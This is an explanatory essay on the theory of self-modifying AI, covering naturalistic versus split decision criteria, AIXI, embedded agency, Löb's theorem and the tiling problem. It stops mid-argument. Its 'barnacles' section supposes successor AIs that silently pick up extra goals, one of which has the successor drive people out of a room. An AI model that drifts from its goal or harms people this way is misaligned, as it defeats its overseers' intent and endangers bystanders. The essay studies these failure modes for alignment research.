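# Should an AI treat agents as a special category, and can that category be defined?

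## What would it mean for an AI to have a special category for agents?

In AI theory, an agent is roughly a system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal. A chess program and a person both fit that description. It is less clear whether a thermostat or a company does, and researchers have proposed several formal definitions. An AI that plans may have to deal with agents it did not make, may build agents of its own, and may change its own program. Its designer can put agents in a special category, which the AI's design handles separately from everything else, or can treat them as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks and motors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued for the ordinary treatment in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) and called it the naturalistic principle.

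Suppose an AI's only goal is for a certain coin to end up in a certain slot. The AI controls levers that move a mechanical arm, and it can pull them in an order that puts the coin in the slot. It can also use the arm to build a robot with the same goal and let the robot move the coin. Or it can rewrite its own program, perhaps adding a better routine for working the levers, and then pull them.

In everyday terms, these are three kinds of action: moving an object, making an agent and changing oneself. They differ much less as physical events. In each case, signals leave the AI's processor and change a piece of matter, and the coin becomes more or less likely to reach the slot. An AI could therefore use one decision criterion (the condition an action must meet before the AI takes it) for everything it does. It would estimate each plan's chance of success and compare the estimates, treating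 both the robot and the new program as complicated objects whose behaviour is hard to predict. This kind of criterion is naturalistic. A split criterion has one rule for internal changes and another for actions on the outside world. For instance, the AI might pull a lever whenever the odds look good, but rewrite its program only after proving that the new version will keep the goal.

The two designs can lead to different choices from identical predictions. Suppose the AI gives the levers a 90 percent chance of success and the rewritten program 95 percent, but can find no proof about the rewritten program. It rewrites itself if it uses a naturalistic criterion, but pulls the levers if it uses the split criterion. The split criterion also leaves the robot's case open until someone decides whether building a robot counts as an outside action, like pulling a lever, or belongs with writing a new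 program.

### A label in the rule and a concept in the model

A special category can be part of the AI's decision criterion or of its world model, the part of the AI that predicts what will happen. In a decision criterion, the category is a label. A test in the code sorts each action, and the result determines which rule the AI applies. The programmer writes the test before the AI has seen any of the cases. If the test sorts a case wrongly, the AI applies the wrong rule, and experience may not correct the mistake, because the label isn't a prediction that observations could contradict.

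The concept of an agent belongs in an AI's world model if it improves the AI's predictions. An AI that models a robot as pursuing a coin can predict that the robot will go around a box in its path, without simulating the robot's circuits. If the robot instead drives into the box and keeps pushing, the prediction fails, and the AI can model the robot as a machine on a fixed course. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI agents, describes high-level models in a similar way. Models built from objects such as tables and chairs are approximations, according to the essay, and a serious conflict with a more detailed model can be a reason to revise either one.

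An argument against the label is not automatically an argument against the concept. The objection that a programmer cannot list in advance everything that should count as an agent is a serious problem for a test fixed in code, but much less of a problem for a concept that the AI can revise. Drawing a distinction also doesn't require a second rule. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical account of AI agents that modify themselves, divides all tasks into user tasks and self-modification tasks, with no overlap. A user task ends in something for the user, while a self-modification task ends in a modification or a failure to produce one. Yet the same agent performs both kinds of task, and a single probabilistic rule from tasks to outcomes represents it.

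The distinction between a label and a concept can be unclear. A programmer could write a rule that consults the AI's learned concept of an agent, so that every revision of the concept would change which rule applies. A world model can also contain a category that the AI cannot revise. MIRI's example is game theory, which divides the world into agents and everything else and gives the agents special handling. The essay calls this "almost as bad as dualistic models of agency". Observations cannot change which things count as agents, because the division is part of the formalism. The essay's alternative relies on reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would contradict itself. Agents and their surroundings can then be treated as the same type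 of computation, but the agents in this theory need unlimited computing power.

### The agent outside its world

The comparison with "dualistic models" refers to a much older and more common special category. In a dualistic model, also called Cartesian, the agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The standard example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, presented as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes. The agent writes actions on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access.

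Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI's choice of action in cycle $k$ of a life of $m$ cycles as one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment. $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ and produces observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The last sum includes only the programs whose output matches a given history, and it weights each by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The sums and maxima alternate, with the sums averaging over what the environment might do at each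 future step and the maxima selecting the best action.

When AIXI faces the coin problem, it gets a reward of 1 in every cycle in which the coin is in the slot. Some programs $q$ describe a world where certain lever movements carry the coin across. Others describe a world where certain movements produce a robot that carries it across. AIXI treats both as regularities connecting its actions to its rewards, so it has no special category for robots.

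AIXI's own actions enter $U$ from outside, and no $q$ produces them. In the formula, every later action comes from a further maximisation, whatever has happened in the world by then. AIXI could learn that its outputs no longer affect anything after a certain event, such as its hardware breaking, but it has no hypothesis in which the event leaves a different program choosing its actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, say that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and compare it to a person playing a video game.

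In the 2012 article, Hutter imagined AIXI controlling a humanoid robot. He thought it would probably improve itself, since this would raise its reward, and would probably copy itself if it believed the copies would be useful. He offered these informal expectations in a list of open questions, and the formula only partly supports them. If the robot had stronger arms, it would respond better to the same motor commands, and some $q$ can describe that. But nothing in the formula represents a change to the process that selects the commands.

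A dualistic model therefore already contains a special category with one member, the agent itself. Everything else, including other agents, is part of the environment. A designer who starts from this framework builds in that division even without writing the word "agent" into the code. The framework is also the usual one. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), the standard theory of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) likewise treats an agent's policy as separate from its world.

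Meulemans and colleagues show how the division can change behaviour, using a game between two identical copies of an AI. Each copy gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the rest of the world defects. The paper's embedded agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include them, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose, so it cooperates. Decision theorists disagree about whether that is rational, and the question arises only because the agent treats its own choice as one more fact about the world.

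### The agent inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls an agent "embedded" if it is part of the environment it acts on. (Hutter also called AIXI "embedded" in an environment, but meant only that it interacts with one.) *Embedded Agency* lists four features of embedded agents, and the coin AI has all of them once it is a physical machine in a room.

An embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. Its camera and levers are the intended ones, but heat from its processor also affects the room, and a technician with a screwdriver can affect the processor. The agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot store an exact model of a world that includes itself. It can reason about itself and improve itself. It is also made of parts similar to those around it. For example, the chip that runs its program could be the same model as the chip in a nearby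 robot. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these four features as separate problems. An agent can improve itself because it is made of parts, for example, and a much larger environment may hold copies of the agent, which makes it unclear where its outputs end.

Moving the agent into the world takes away something that dualistic models supplied for free. AIXI can ask what would follow from each action because the actions are inputs that it may set to anything. An embedded agent that knows itself well may be able to predict what it will do. If the coin AI is certain that it will pull the levers, it gives probability zero to building the robot. The probability that the coin reaches the slot, given that it builds the robot, is then

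$$P(\text{coin}\mid\text{robot})=\frac{P(\text{coin and robot})}{P(\text{robot})}=\frac{0}{0},$$

which has no value. Demski and Garrabrant treat the question of how an embedded agent should evaluate actions it will not take as an open problem. Dualism, then, is more than an oversight, since it keeps the menu of options well defined.

Wyeth and Hutter examined a direct repair, a version of AIXI that models its actions and observations with one distribution, as products of the same underlying rules. They proved that its beliefs can fail in a very simple environment that only returns each action as the next reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability it assigns to what actually happens shrinks toward zero. But their proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever pick such a sequence itself. They also proved that a standard adjustment to the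 distribution lets the agent learn any deterministic environment. The failure is a reason to expect that dropping the category of one will be difficult, but it is far from showing that it can't be done.

We can also keep the dualistic picture as a description that holds under certain conditions. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) model an agent as a finite region of a larger computation. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its immediate neighbourhood. Patterns in this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle a patch of cells could be an agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the surroundings can influence the agent's internal state only through its input cells, then the agent behaves exactly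 like a policy interacting with a separate environment. The border between agent and environment then depends on how influence flows, and it can disappear if something changes the agent's internal state by another route, as the technician's screwdriver could in the coin AI's case.

### Changing oneself as building a successor

An embedded AI's program is a pattern stored in hardware, and the AI can act on that hardware as it acts on the coin. Self-modification is a change an AI makes to its own program or hardware. A successor is either an agent that an AI builds or the AI itself after a self-modification. The word covers both because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff view self-modification as something that can also be described as building a new agent. In their example, someone who wants a road built could attach stronger arms to their body to lift the paving stones. We could equally well say that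 they build a new creature with similar goals and stronger arms, and then replace themselves with it.

The coin AI's options look more alike on this view. Suppose it builds the robot, loads the robot with an improved version of its own program, and switches itself off. An improved program is then working on the coin and the old one is gone, much as if the AI had rewritten itself in place. In either case, the AI had to judge whether an agent that did not yet exist would get the coin into the slot. Demski and Garrabrant similarly use the heading "robust delegation" to cover an agent that learns over time, one that makes a large improvement to itself, and one that builds a powerful tool, because in each case the present agent has to rely on something more capable than itself.

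An agent that modifies itself can change its goal as well as its means of pursuing that goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) gives one formal model of an agent that can change its future policy (how it chooses actions) and another of an agent that can change its future utility function (what it values). Either change can be described as creating a successor. A successor with a changed policy pursues the coin differently, and one with a changed utility function may have no interest in the coin. An agent that cares about the coin has a reason to avoid creating a successor that doesn't, whether in a robot's body or its own.

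Some current software works this way. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), a "self-modification" starts with a parent agent and produces a child that differs from it by one focused change. Several exploratory children can start from the same parent. The term "self-modification" therefore covers building a new agent even when that agent doesn't replace the old one.

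The equivalence depends on what counts as the AI. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) points out that a neural network, the network together with the optimizer that trains it, and a whole automated training pipeline are different systems, so anyone claiming self-modification has to say which one they mean. The equivalence also doesn't make the two options equally safe. If an AI builds a faulty robot, it is still there to repair the robot or switch it off, but if it overwrites itself with a faulty program, the original AI is no longer there to fix the mistake. A naturalistic criterion can count this against rewriting, just as it would count a lever's breaking on first use against pulling it.

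## Why would a designer give self-modification its own rule?

A naturalistic criterion treats rewriting a program like any other action that could achieve the AI's goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff favour that approach, but their paper also contains two reasons for giving self-modification a separate rule. The first is to protect the AI's goal, which can drift between versions of the program even when every version passes a test of its results. The second is to avoid the Löbian obstacle, a consequence of a theorem in mathematical logic that keeps an AI from trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

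The AI in their paper acts only on proofs. It has a complete logical description of a small, predictable world and a goal that any outcome either meets or doesn't. No real AI is like this. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the online announcement of the paper, concedes that this kind of logic suits few environments outside a computer chip. It defends the simplification with an analogy to chess, arguing that someone who can't describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power is too confused about the game to design one with limited power.

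### Barnacles

Let $G$ be the statement that the coin ends up in the slot, and suppose the coin AI will build any successor that it can prove will achieve $G$. One candidate has a slightly different goal. It works for $G\land B$, where $\land$ means "and" and $B$ is the statement that every lever in the room ends up polished. If the AI can prove that this candidate will achieve $G\land B$, a trivial step of logic completes the test:

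$$(G\land B)\to G$$

The arrow means "if … then". Whenever the coin is in the slot and the levers are polished, the coin is in the slot, so the candidate passes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call an extra requirement like $B$ a barnacle.

The original AI's goal, $G$, requires only that the coin be in the slot, while the successor's goal, $G\land B$, requires polished levers as well. Suppose the test, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's criterion, also lets a successor do nothing, on the ground that inaction is harmless. The original AI can then approve the successor even if the room contains no polish. Without polish, the successor never finds an action that leads to $G\land B$, so it does nothing and the coin stays where it is, whereas the original AI would have pulled the levers.

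A barnacle can do more damage when the successor acts to fulfil it. If $B$ is the statement that nobody else remains in the room, the successor has a reason to drive people out, and the original AI has no reason to object, because $G$ doesn't mention people. Barnacles can also pile up. The successor may build an agent that pursues $G\land B\land C$, which passes the successor's test, and after a hundred generations the coin could be one requirement among a hundred and one. An AI that compared plans by expected utility would refuse a barnacle that wasted time or polish, but it would still be indifferent to any barnacle that didn't lower expected utility as it currently measures it.

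The designer could respond with a special rule that a new version of the program must contain an exact copy of the old goal. A stricter rule would hard-wire the goal by storing it in memory that no version of the program can overwrite. Either way, self-modification now has a different criterion from other actions, since it makes no sense to require that a lever pull contain a copy of the goal.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reply that a stored goal has no effect until some other part of the system reads it, so the designer has to freeze those parts too. Suppose the hard-wired goal is "object 17 is at location 4", and a table in the AI's world model lists the coin as object 17 and the slot as location 4. The AI then installs a better vision program, which builds a new table in which object 17 is the lid of a jar. The goal is unchanged, but the AI now works to put a lid in the slot. To prevent this,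 the designer must freeze the table and the vision program that fills it, as well as the planner, because a new planner might look up the goal differently or ignore it. But these are the parts whose improvement would make the AI more capable.

Freezing all the code may still not be enough. One commenter on the announcement sketched an AI with an unchangeable thinking algorithm, an unchangeable decision algorithm that contains the goal, and a database of beliefs that the AI can revise. The commenter noted that this design has a weakness, because the goal makes sense only in the context of certain beliefs, and beliefs can change. For example, the coin AI's database could come to include the false belief that object 17 is the lid, even if none of the code changed.

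### Why a rewrite might need a proof

Copying the goal was meant to stop a gradual drift, and a similar worry about many small steps explains why Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study proofs at all. If each rewrite has an independent chance $p$ of a catastrophic error, the chance of getting through $n$ rewrites without one is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

When $p$ is one in a thousand and $n$ is a thousand, the chance of surviving every rewrite is about 37 percent. One case raised in the discussion under the announcement is a billion successive rewrites. For a 99 percent chance of surviving that many, $p$ would have to be about one in a hundred billion, and no realistic number of test runs could establish such a rate. With proofs, however, if the axioms are true, everything that follows from them is true, so the billionth proof is no riskier than the first.

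The announcement adds that self-modification, at least early on, happens inside a computer chip, which is far more predictable than a room with a mechanical arm in it. A designer could therefore require proofs about code while accepting good odds for predictions about coins. The announcement itself recommends something like mathematical proof only for certain self-modifications during some stages of development, such as changes to code that affects how the AI represents or interprets its goals.

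Commenters disputed the step from many rewrites to proof. One pointed out that the total risk stays below 2 percent if the successive risks are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on. Another asked what would make the risks fall so quickly. A third commenter proposed keeping track of a quantity $X_t$ between 0 and 1 that measures the AI's condition after $t$ steps, where 0 is a catastrophe from which there is no return. Suppose the AI takes only steps for which

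$$\mathbb{E}[X_{t+1}\mid \text{what it knows at } t]\ \ge\ X_t,$$

so that on average its condition never gets worse. The probability that it never reaches 0 is then at least $X_0$, its starting value. An AI that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99 percent chance of never failing, however many steps it takes, and it needs no proof that any single step is safe. The mathematics is sound, but nobody in the discussion could name a measurable quantity to serve as $X_t$. The proposal shows that proof is not the only conceivable protection against accumulating risk, without supplying a usable alternative.

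*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different doubt, arguing that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. The agent must first assume probabilities for its observations and for the reliability of its own memory, and these assumptions are arbitrary, according to the book. The doubt applies to proofs about the chip as well as the room, because a proof about a program is worth little if the memory that stores the program can fail. The argument about accumulation is unaffected where the axioms do hold.

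The same book describes Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design that already has a special rule for rewriting itself. One part of its initial program is a policy for dealing with the environment. The other part searches for a replacement program and a proof that the replacement will achieve more utility than the current one. The machine replaces its program only when it finds such a proof, but the policy needs no proof to act on the outside world.

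### From "the successor proved it" to "it is true"

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's basic criterion has no such division. It requires a proof for every action, whether the action pulls a lever or builds an agent. Let $b$ be an action and $\bar b$ the statement that the AI performs it. Let $\varnothing$ be a default outcome that the designer considers harmless, such as nothing of importance happening. $T$ is the AI's proof system, that is, its axioms and rules of inference, and $T\vdash\varphi$ means that $T$ proves the statement $\varphi$. The AI performs $b$ only if

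$$T\vdash \bar b\to(\varnothing\lor G),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". In words, it takes an action only if it has proved that the action leads to the goal or to the harmless default.

Now let $b$ be the action of building a successor that uses the same proof system and the same criterion. The parent can read the successor's code and see that its motors move only after it has found the required proof. Writing $\Box\varphi$ for "there is a proof of $\varphi$ in $T$" and $\forall c$ for "for every action $c$ open to the successor", the parent can prove

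$$\bar b\to\forall c\,\big(\bar c\to\Box[\,\bar c\to(\varnothing\lor G)\,]\big).$$

If the parent builds the successor, then every action the successor takes is one that it has proved to be good. To satisfy its own criterion, the parent needs the same statement without the box:

$$\bar b\to\forall c\,\big(\bar c\to(\varnothing\lor G)\big).$$

To justify building the successor, the parent only needs to prove that every action the successor takes leads to the goal or the default, since it can already prove that nothing bad happens if the successor takes no action. The only missing step is from $\Box\varphi$ ($\varphi$ is provable) to $\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the statement that a given action leads to a good outcome. Most people would take that step without noticing it, because the successor uses the parent's own axioms and rules, and the parent acts on what it proves with them.

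Löb's theorem, which the mathematician Martin Löb proved in 1955, blocks the step. It applies to any proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

$$\text{if } T\vdash\Box\varphi\to\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi.$$

As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system such as $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can also prove $\varphi$. The parent wants this step from "provable" to "true" for every action open to the successor, including smashing the slot with the arm. But if $T$ proved "if there is a proof that smashing the slot is good, then smashing the slot is good", then by Löb's theorem $T$ would also prove that smashing the slot is good.

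The proof uses three properties of the box: if $T$ proves a sentence, it can prove that the sentence is provable; if $T$ can prove an implication and its first half, it can prove the second half; and $T$ can prove that anything provable is provably provable. It also uses the fact that arithmetic allows self-referential sentences. Suppose $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, and let $L$ be a sentence equivalent to "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$".

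1. $L\leftrightarrow(\Box L\to\varphi)$, by construction.
2. $\Box\,(L\to(\Box L\to\varphi))$, because $T$ can prove that it proves line 1.
3. $\Box L\to(\Box\Box L\to\Box\varphi)$, by distributing the box over both implications in line 2.
4. $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$, because anything provable is provably provable.
5. $\Box L\to\Box\varphi$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box L\to\varphi$, from line 5 and the assumption that $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$.
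7. $L$, because line 6 is what $L$ is equivalent to.
8. $\Box L$, because $T$ has just proved $L$.
9. $\varphi$, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works for any $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", the assumption amounts to a statement that $T$ is consistent, and the conclusion is a contradiction. That case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, according to which a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

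The argument also applies when the box means "known" or "believed" instead of "provable". *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual formal logics of knowledge and belief give their operators the same three properties. If such a logic contains self-referring sentences, its standard assumptions about knowledge or belief make it inconsistent. A designer therefore can't remove the difficulty just by replacing "the successor has proved it" with "the successor knows it" in one of these logics.

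### Trusting an assistant and trusting a successor

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, separates the problem of trusting a proof from the harder problem of trusting an agent to act. In his example, a machine may perform a certain action once it has verified a statement $A$. It builds an assistant that it knows reasons in the same proof system, and the assistant reports having proved $A$. The machine can't act on the report, because it has learned only that $A$ is provable ($\Box A$). It has to fetch the proof and check every line, although it already knows how the check will turn out. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* describes a similar case in which an AI comes across a theorem prover it did not build and can't use a helpful lemma shown on the prover's display.

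The machine can get stuck even without an assistant. Weaver points out that it might find a short proof that a proof of $A$ exists, while the proof of $A$ is too long for any computer to write out. The machine then can't act on what it has proved about its own reasoning.

Line-by-line checking works for the assistant's lemma because its proof is finished, but a successor will act on proofs it has not yet found. According to Weaver, the parent has to affirm in advance that any judgement the successor might make is correct. He extends this problem to a machine about to rewrite its own source code. Ideally, the machine would first establish that everything it proves after the rewrite will be true, but it can't establish this even for its current program.

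A statement about *every* future action raises another problem, which set theory illustrates. ZFC, the standard list of axioms for mathematics, is infinite. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms, and can also prove that such a proof exists for every finite set. But if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that every finite set is consistent. A contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so that would amount to proving its own consistency, which it can't do. ZFC can therefore prove that every case is provable, but not that every case is true. Weaver shows that any consistent proof system containing arithmetic has this gap.

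### A criterion that approves everything

If the missing step is from $\Box A$ to $A$, the designer could let the AI act on either one. Weaver considers this repair, and it solves the case of the assistant because the AI may now act when it learns that $A$ is provable. But suppose the AI proves "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable" without proving either part separately. It still can't act, even though either part would permit the action. Letting it also act on "$A$ is provably provable" and every longer version doesn't help with this case.

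The designer also cannot tell the AI to ignore the word "provable" wherever it occurs. Weaver's counterexample is the theorem of arithmetic that if arithmetic proves its own consistency, then arithmetic proves that 0 = 1. Removing the references to proof gives "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

A criterion that refers to itself looks like a neater way to cover all the layers at once. Let $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$ abbreviate the statement $\bar b\to(\varnothing\lor G)$, and let the AI perform $b$ only if it can prove $\psi(b)$, where

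$$\psi(b)\leftrightarrow \mathrm{Safe}(b)\lor\Box\psi(b).$$

An action meets the criterion if it is safe or if the AI can prove that it meets the criterion. The designer hopes that following the chain of proofs downwards will eventually lead to a proof of safety.

Löb's theorem removes the need for any such arrival. An "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is, so the definition immediately gives

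$$\Box\psi(b)\to\psi(b).$$

This is the premise of Löb's theorem, with $\psi(b)$ in place of $\varphi$, so $T$ proves $\psi(b)$. The argument doesn't use $\mathrm{Safe}(b)$, so it works for every action. Because each action meets the criterion by provably meeting it, the AI may pull the levers, smash the slot or build a robot that does either.

### The split criterion

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe how a boundary between the AI and the world would prevent this collapse. The designer sorts actions with two labels. $\mathrm{externalOK}$ applies to actions on the outside world and $\mathrm{internalOK}$ to changes inside the AI. Leaving out the harmless default for brevity, the criterion is

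$$\begin{aligned}\psi(b)\leftrightarrow\ &\big[\mathrm{externalOK}(b)\to(\bar b\to G)\big]\\ \land\ &\big[\mathrm{internalOK}(b)\to\big(\bar b\to\forall c\,(\bar c\to\Box\psi(c))\big)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The first line covers external actions, such as pulling the third lever, and requires that the coin end up in the slot. The second line covers internal actions, such as installing a new routine for working the levers. After such an action, the AI must be in a state where it takes an action $c$ only if it can prove that $c$ meets this same criterion. As before, the AI performs $b$ only when it has proved $\psi(b)$.

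For the new lever routine, the AI has to prove that the rewritten program will choose its actions by sending no command to the motors without a proof. It can check this by inspecting the part of the program that sends the commands. It does not have to prove that the commands will move the coin. The second line ends at $\Box\psi(c)$, so the AI never has to get from $\Box\psi(c)$ to $\psi(c)$, the step that Löb's theorem blocked.

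A designer outside the AI can take that step. If the designer is confident that $T$ proves only truths, they can conclude that every action of the rewritten program meets $\psi$, because the program has proved that it does. An external action gets the coin into the slot, and an internal action leads to another program for which the same reasoning holds. The AI's rule for rewriting relies on a confidence in $T$ that the designer has but the AI can't express.

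The collapse does not recur either, because the clause about provable approval is now available only to internal actions. Without the labels, the designer might have accepted any action that leads *either* to the goal *or* to a state in which the AI takes only provably approved actions:

$$\psi(b)\leftrightarrow\big(\bar b\to G\lor\forall c\,(\bar c\to\Box\psi(c))\big).$$

Let $U$ be the statement that every action meets this criterion. If $U$ is provable, then every later action is provably approved, so the second alternative holds whatever the AI does, and $U$ is true. Thus $T$ proves $\Box U\to U$ and, by Löb's theorem, $U$. With the labels in place, the same argument fails for external actions. A proof that all actions meet the split criterion would satisfy the second line for every internal change, but the first line would still require that smashing the slot put the coin in it. Löb's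 theorem doesn't help there because the first line contains no $\Box$.

Even if the labels are right, the criterion allows a rewrite that produces an inactive program, since such a program never takes an unapproved action. The criterion keeps the AI from taking unproved actions in the outside world, but it doesn't ensure that the AI ever moves the coin. If the labels are wrong, an action that affects the room could count as internal, and the AI could then take it without proving anything about the coin. Attaching a new processor is also hard to classify, because the processor starts outside the AI and becomes part of it.

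A separate rule for rewriting can still run into the obstacle. In an online discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, one reader asked whether the Gödel machine does, and another, citing a MIRI paper, answered that it does. Before rewriting itself, a Gödel machine must prove that the new program will earn more utility. If the new program will also rewrite itself based on its own proofs, the old one must prove that those proofs are correct. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's split criterion avoids the obstacle because it requires the machine to prove less about an internal change.

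Weaver mentions a more restrictive way to divide the AI, in which the parent forbids the second agent to act and uses it only to prove theorems. The parent then faces the easier problem of trusting an assistant's report. He suggests that for a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about later research on the same problem, similarly preferred work that assumes a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm and lets the AI become very powerful underneath it, because its good properties might then be easier to prove. Both suggestions have the appeal of the hard-wired goal, but they share its difficulty, since the designer has to find a part of the system that can stay fixed without holding back the rest.

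### Three principles that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the Löbian obstacle to a combination of three principles, each of which they consider desirable in a self-modifying AI.

According to the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, an agent should be able to approve a successor without foreseeing its exact actions. If the parent could work out every move in advance, the successor would hardly be smarter than the parent. In the formulas above, the parent follows this principle by reasoning about "every action $c$" that the successor might take, rather than a particular one.

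The *tiling principle* is that an agent should be able to approve successors much like itself, which can then approve successors of their own. The image is of one tile repeating across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. A goal that picks up unrelated additions over time fails to tile, and so does a proof system that grows weaker with each generation.

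Under the *naturalistic principle*, an agent treats itself and other agents as parts of the world, and its decision rule has no special case for creating or changing them.

Giving up any one of the three lets the AI avoid the obstacle. An AI without the Vingean principle could work out each of its successor's actions and prove for itself that each one is good. Löb's theorem would not block this, because the AI would have its own proof of every $\varphi$ it needed. Demski and colleagues give an example from a decision theory in which an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no incentive to modify itself. They find the result unsatisfying because the agent has nothing left to decide later, so the theorem doesn't describe one decision-maker trusting another, and because real agents can't settle everything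 in one huge computation.

If we drop the tiling principle, the successor can have a weaker proof system. Let $T_1$ be $T$ with an added axiom that everything $T$ proves is true. A parent that uses $T_1$ can trust a successor that uses $T$. That successor can't trust another agent that uses $T$, so it has to build one with a still weaker system. If a parent starts with a hundred such axioms added in turn to $T$, its descendants are back to $T$ after a hundred generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

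*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a more hopeful proposal but runs into the same problem. It suggests that an agent can believe, as something outside its logic, that its logic is reliable. The agent could then trust any proof in that logic, whether it or another agent had found it. A reply under the essay points out that the logic and the added belief together form a new system, which gives the agent grounds to trust the old logic but not the new system itself. The agent can rely on successors that have the old logic without the belief, but it has no more reason than before to rely on one that reasons exactly as it does.

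The split criterion gives up the naturalistic principle. A designer might choose to sacrifice this one because the successor can still be cleverer than its parent, with logic just as strong. The obstacle also seems to come from placing the agent inside its world. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, gives his reason for studying the theorem: it is a simple case of the self-reference that arises once a program counts its own actions among the facts about the world. If the AI's own program is outside the universe its ordinary rule covers, that self-reference no longer has to pass through the ordinary rule.

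The obstacle is a reason for a special rule only if the AI must prove that its successors will succeed. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but Armstrong didn't show that a probabilistic agent would trust its successors. A designer who chooses the split criterion to get proofs still has to write the test that decides which actions are internal.

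## Which changes to a program count as self-modification?

A test for internal changes is hard to write even for an AI that never leaves one machine. Suppose the coin AI pulls its third lever, finds that it sticks, and stores that fact. This changes some bits in its memory and how it will act from now on. If storing a fact counts as self-modification, an AI with the split criterion needs a proof about its future behaviour before it can remember that a lever sticks. If storing a fact doesn't count, the designer has to explain how rewriting the planner differs, since that also changes stored bits and later behaviour.

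In the 2013 discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one commenter held that any agent that takes in information is "implicitly self-modifying all the time". A graduate student in machine learning similarly complained that MIRI's model of AI separated self-modification too much from everything else, arguing that almost any form of learning is a type of self-modification. Another commenter wanted a narrower definition, under which an AI is self-modifying only if it is capable of effectively making any change to its source code at any time. The commenter conceded that "capable of" is vague. The definition is also very demanding, since it excludes an AI that can rewrite all but one line of its code.

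### Fixed tables and changing tapes

A pocket calculator stores numbers that affect its later answers, yet hardly anyone would say that it modifies itself. One commenter explained why by comparing it to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape that holds symbols, a finite number of internal states, and a transition table. Each row of the table is an instruction such as "in state 2, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5". The machine changes the symbols on the tape as it runs, but the table stays the same.

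On this proposal, a machine modifies itself when its table changes and only remembers something when its tape changes. As expected, typing 0.7734 into the calculator doesn't count as self-modification, because it changes the display but not the rules the calculator uses to add and multiply. The coin AI's note about the sticking lever belongs on the tape, and a new planner would be a change to the table.

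Universal machines complicate the question. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, because its tape holds a description of the other machine's table and a copy of that machine's tape. At each step, it looks up the matching row in the description and carries it out on the copy. The commenter called this a prime example of self-modification, since the machine takes a new table from its tape. But as someone pointed out in reply, a universal machine is itself a Turing machine, and its own table never changes. Ordinary computers have a similar structure, with fixed circuits in the processor and programs stored in memory with the data. If the processor's circuits are the table, installing a new planner changes only the tape, and no software ever modifies itself.

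The reply suggested looking at the imitated machine instead. Let $V$ be a machine that can rewrite its own table as it runs, and let a universal machine $U_1$ imitate it:

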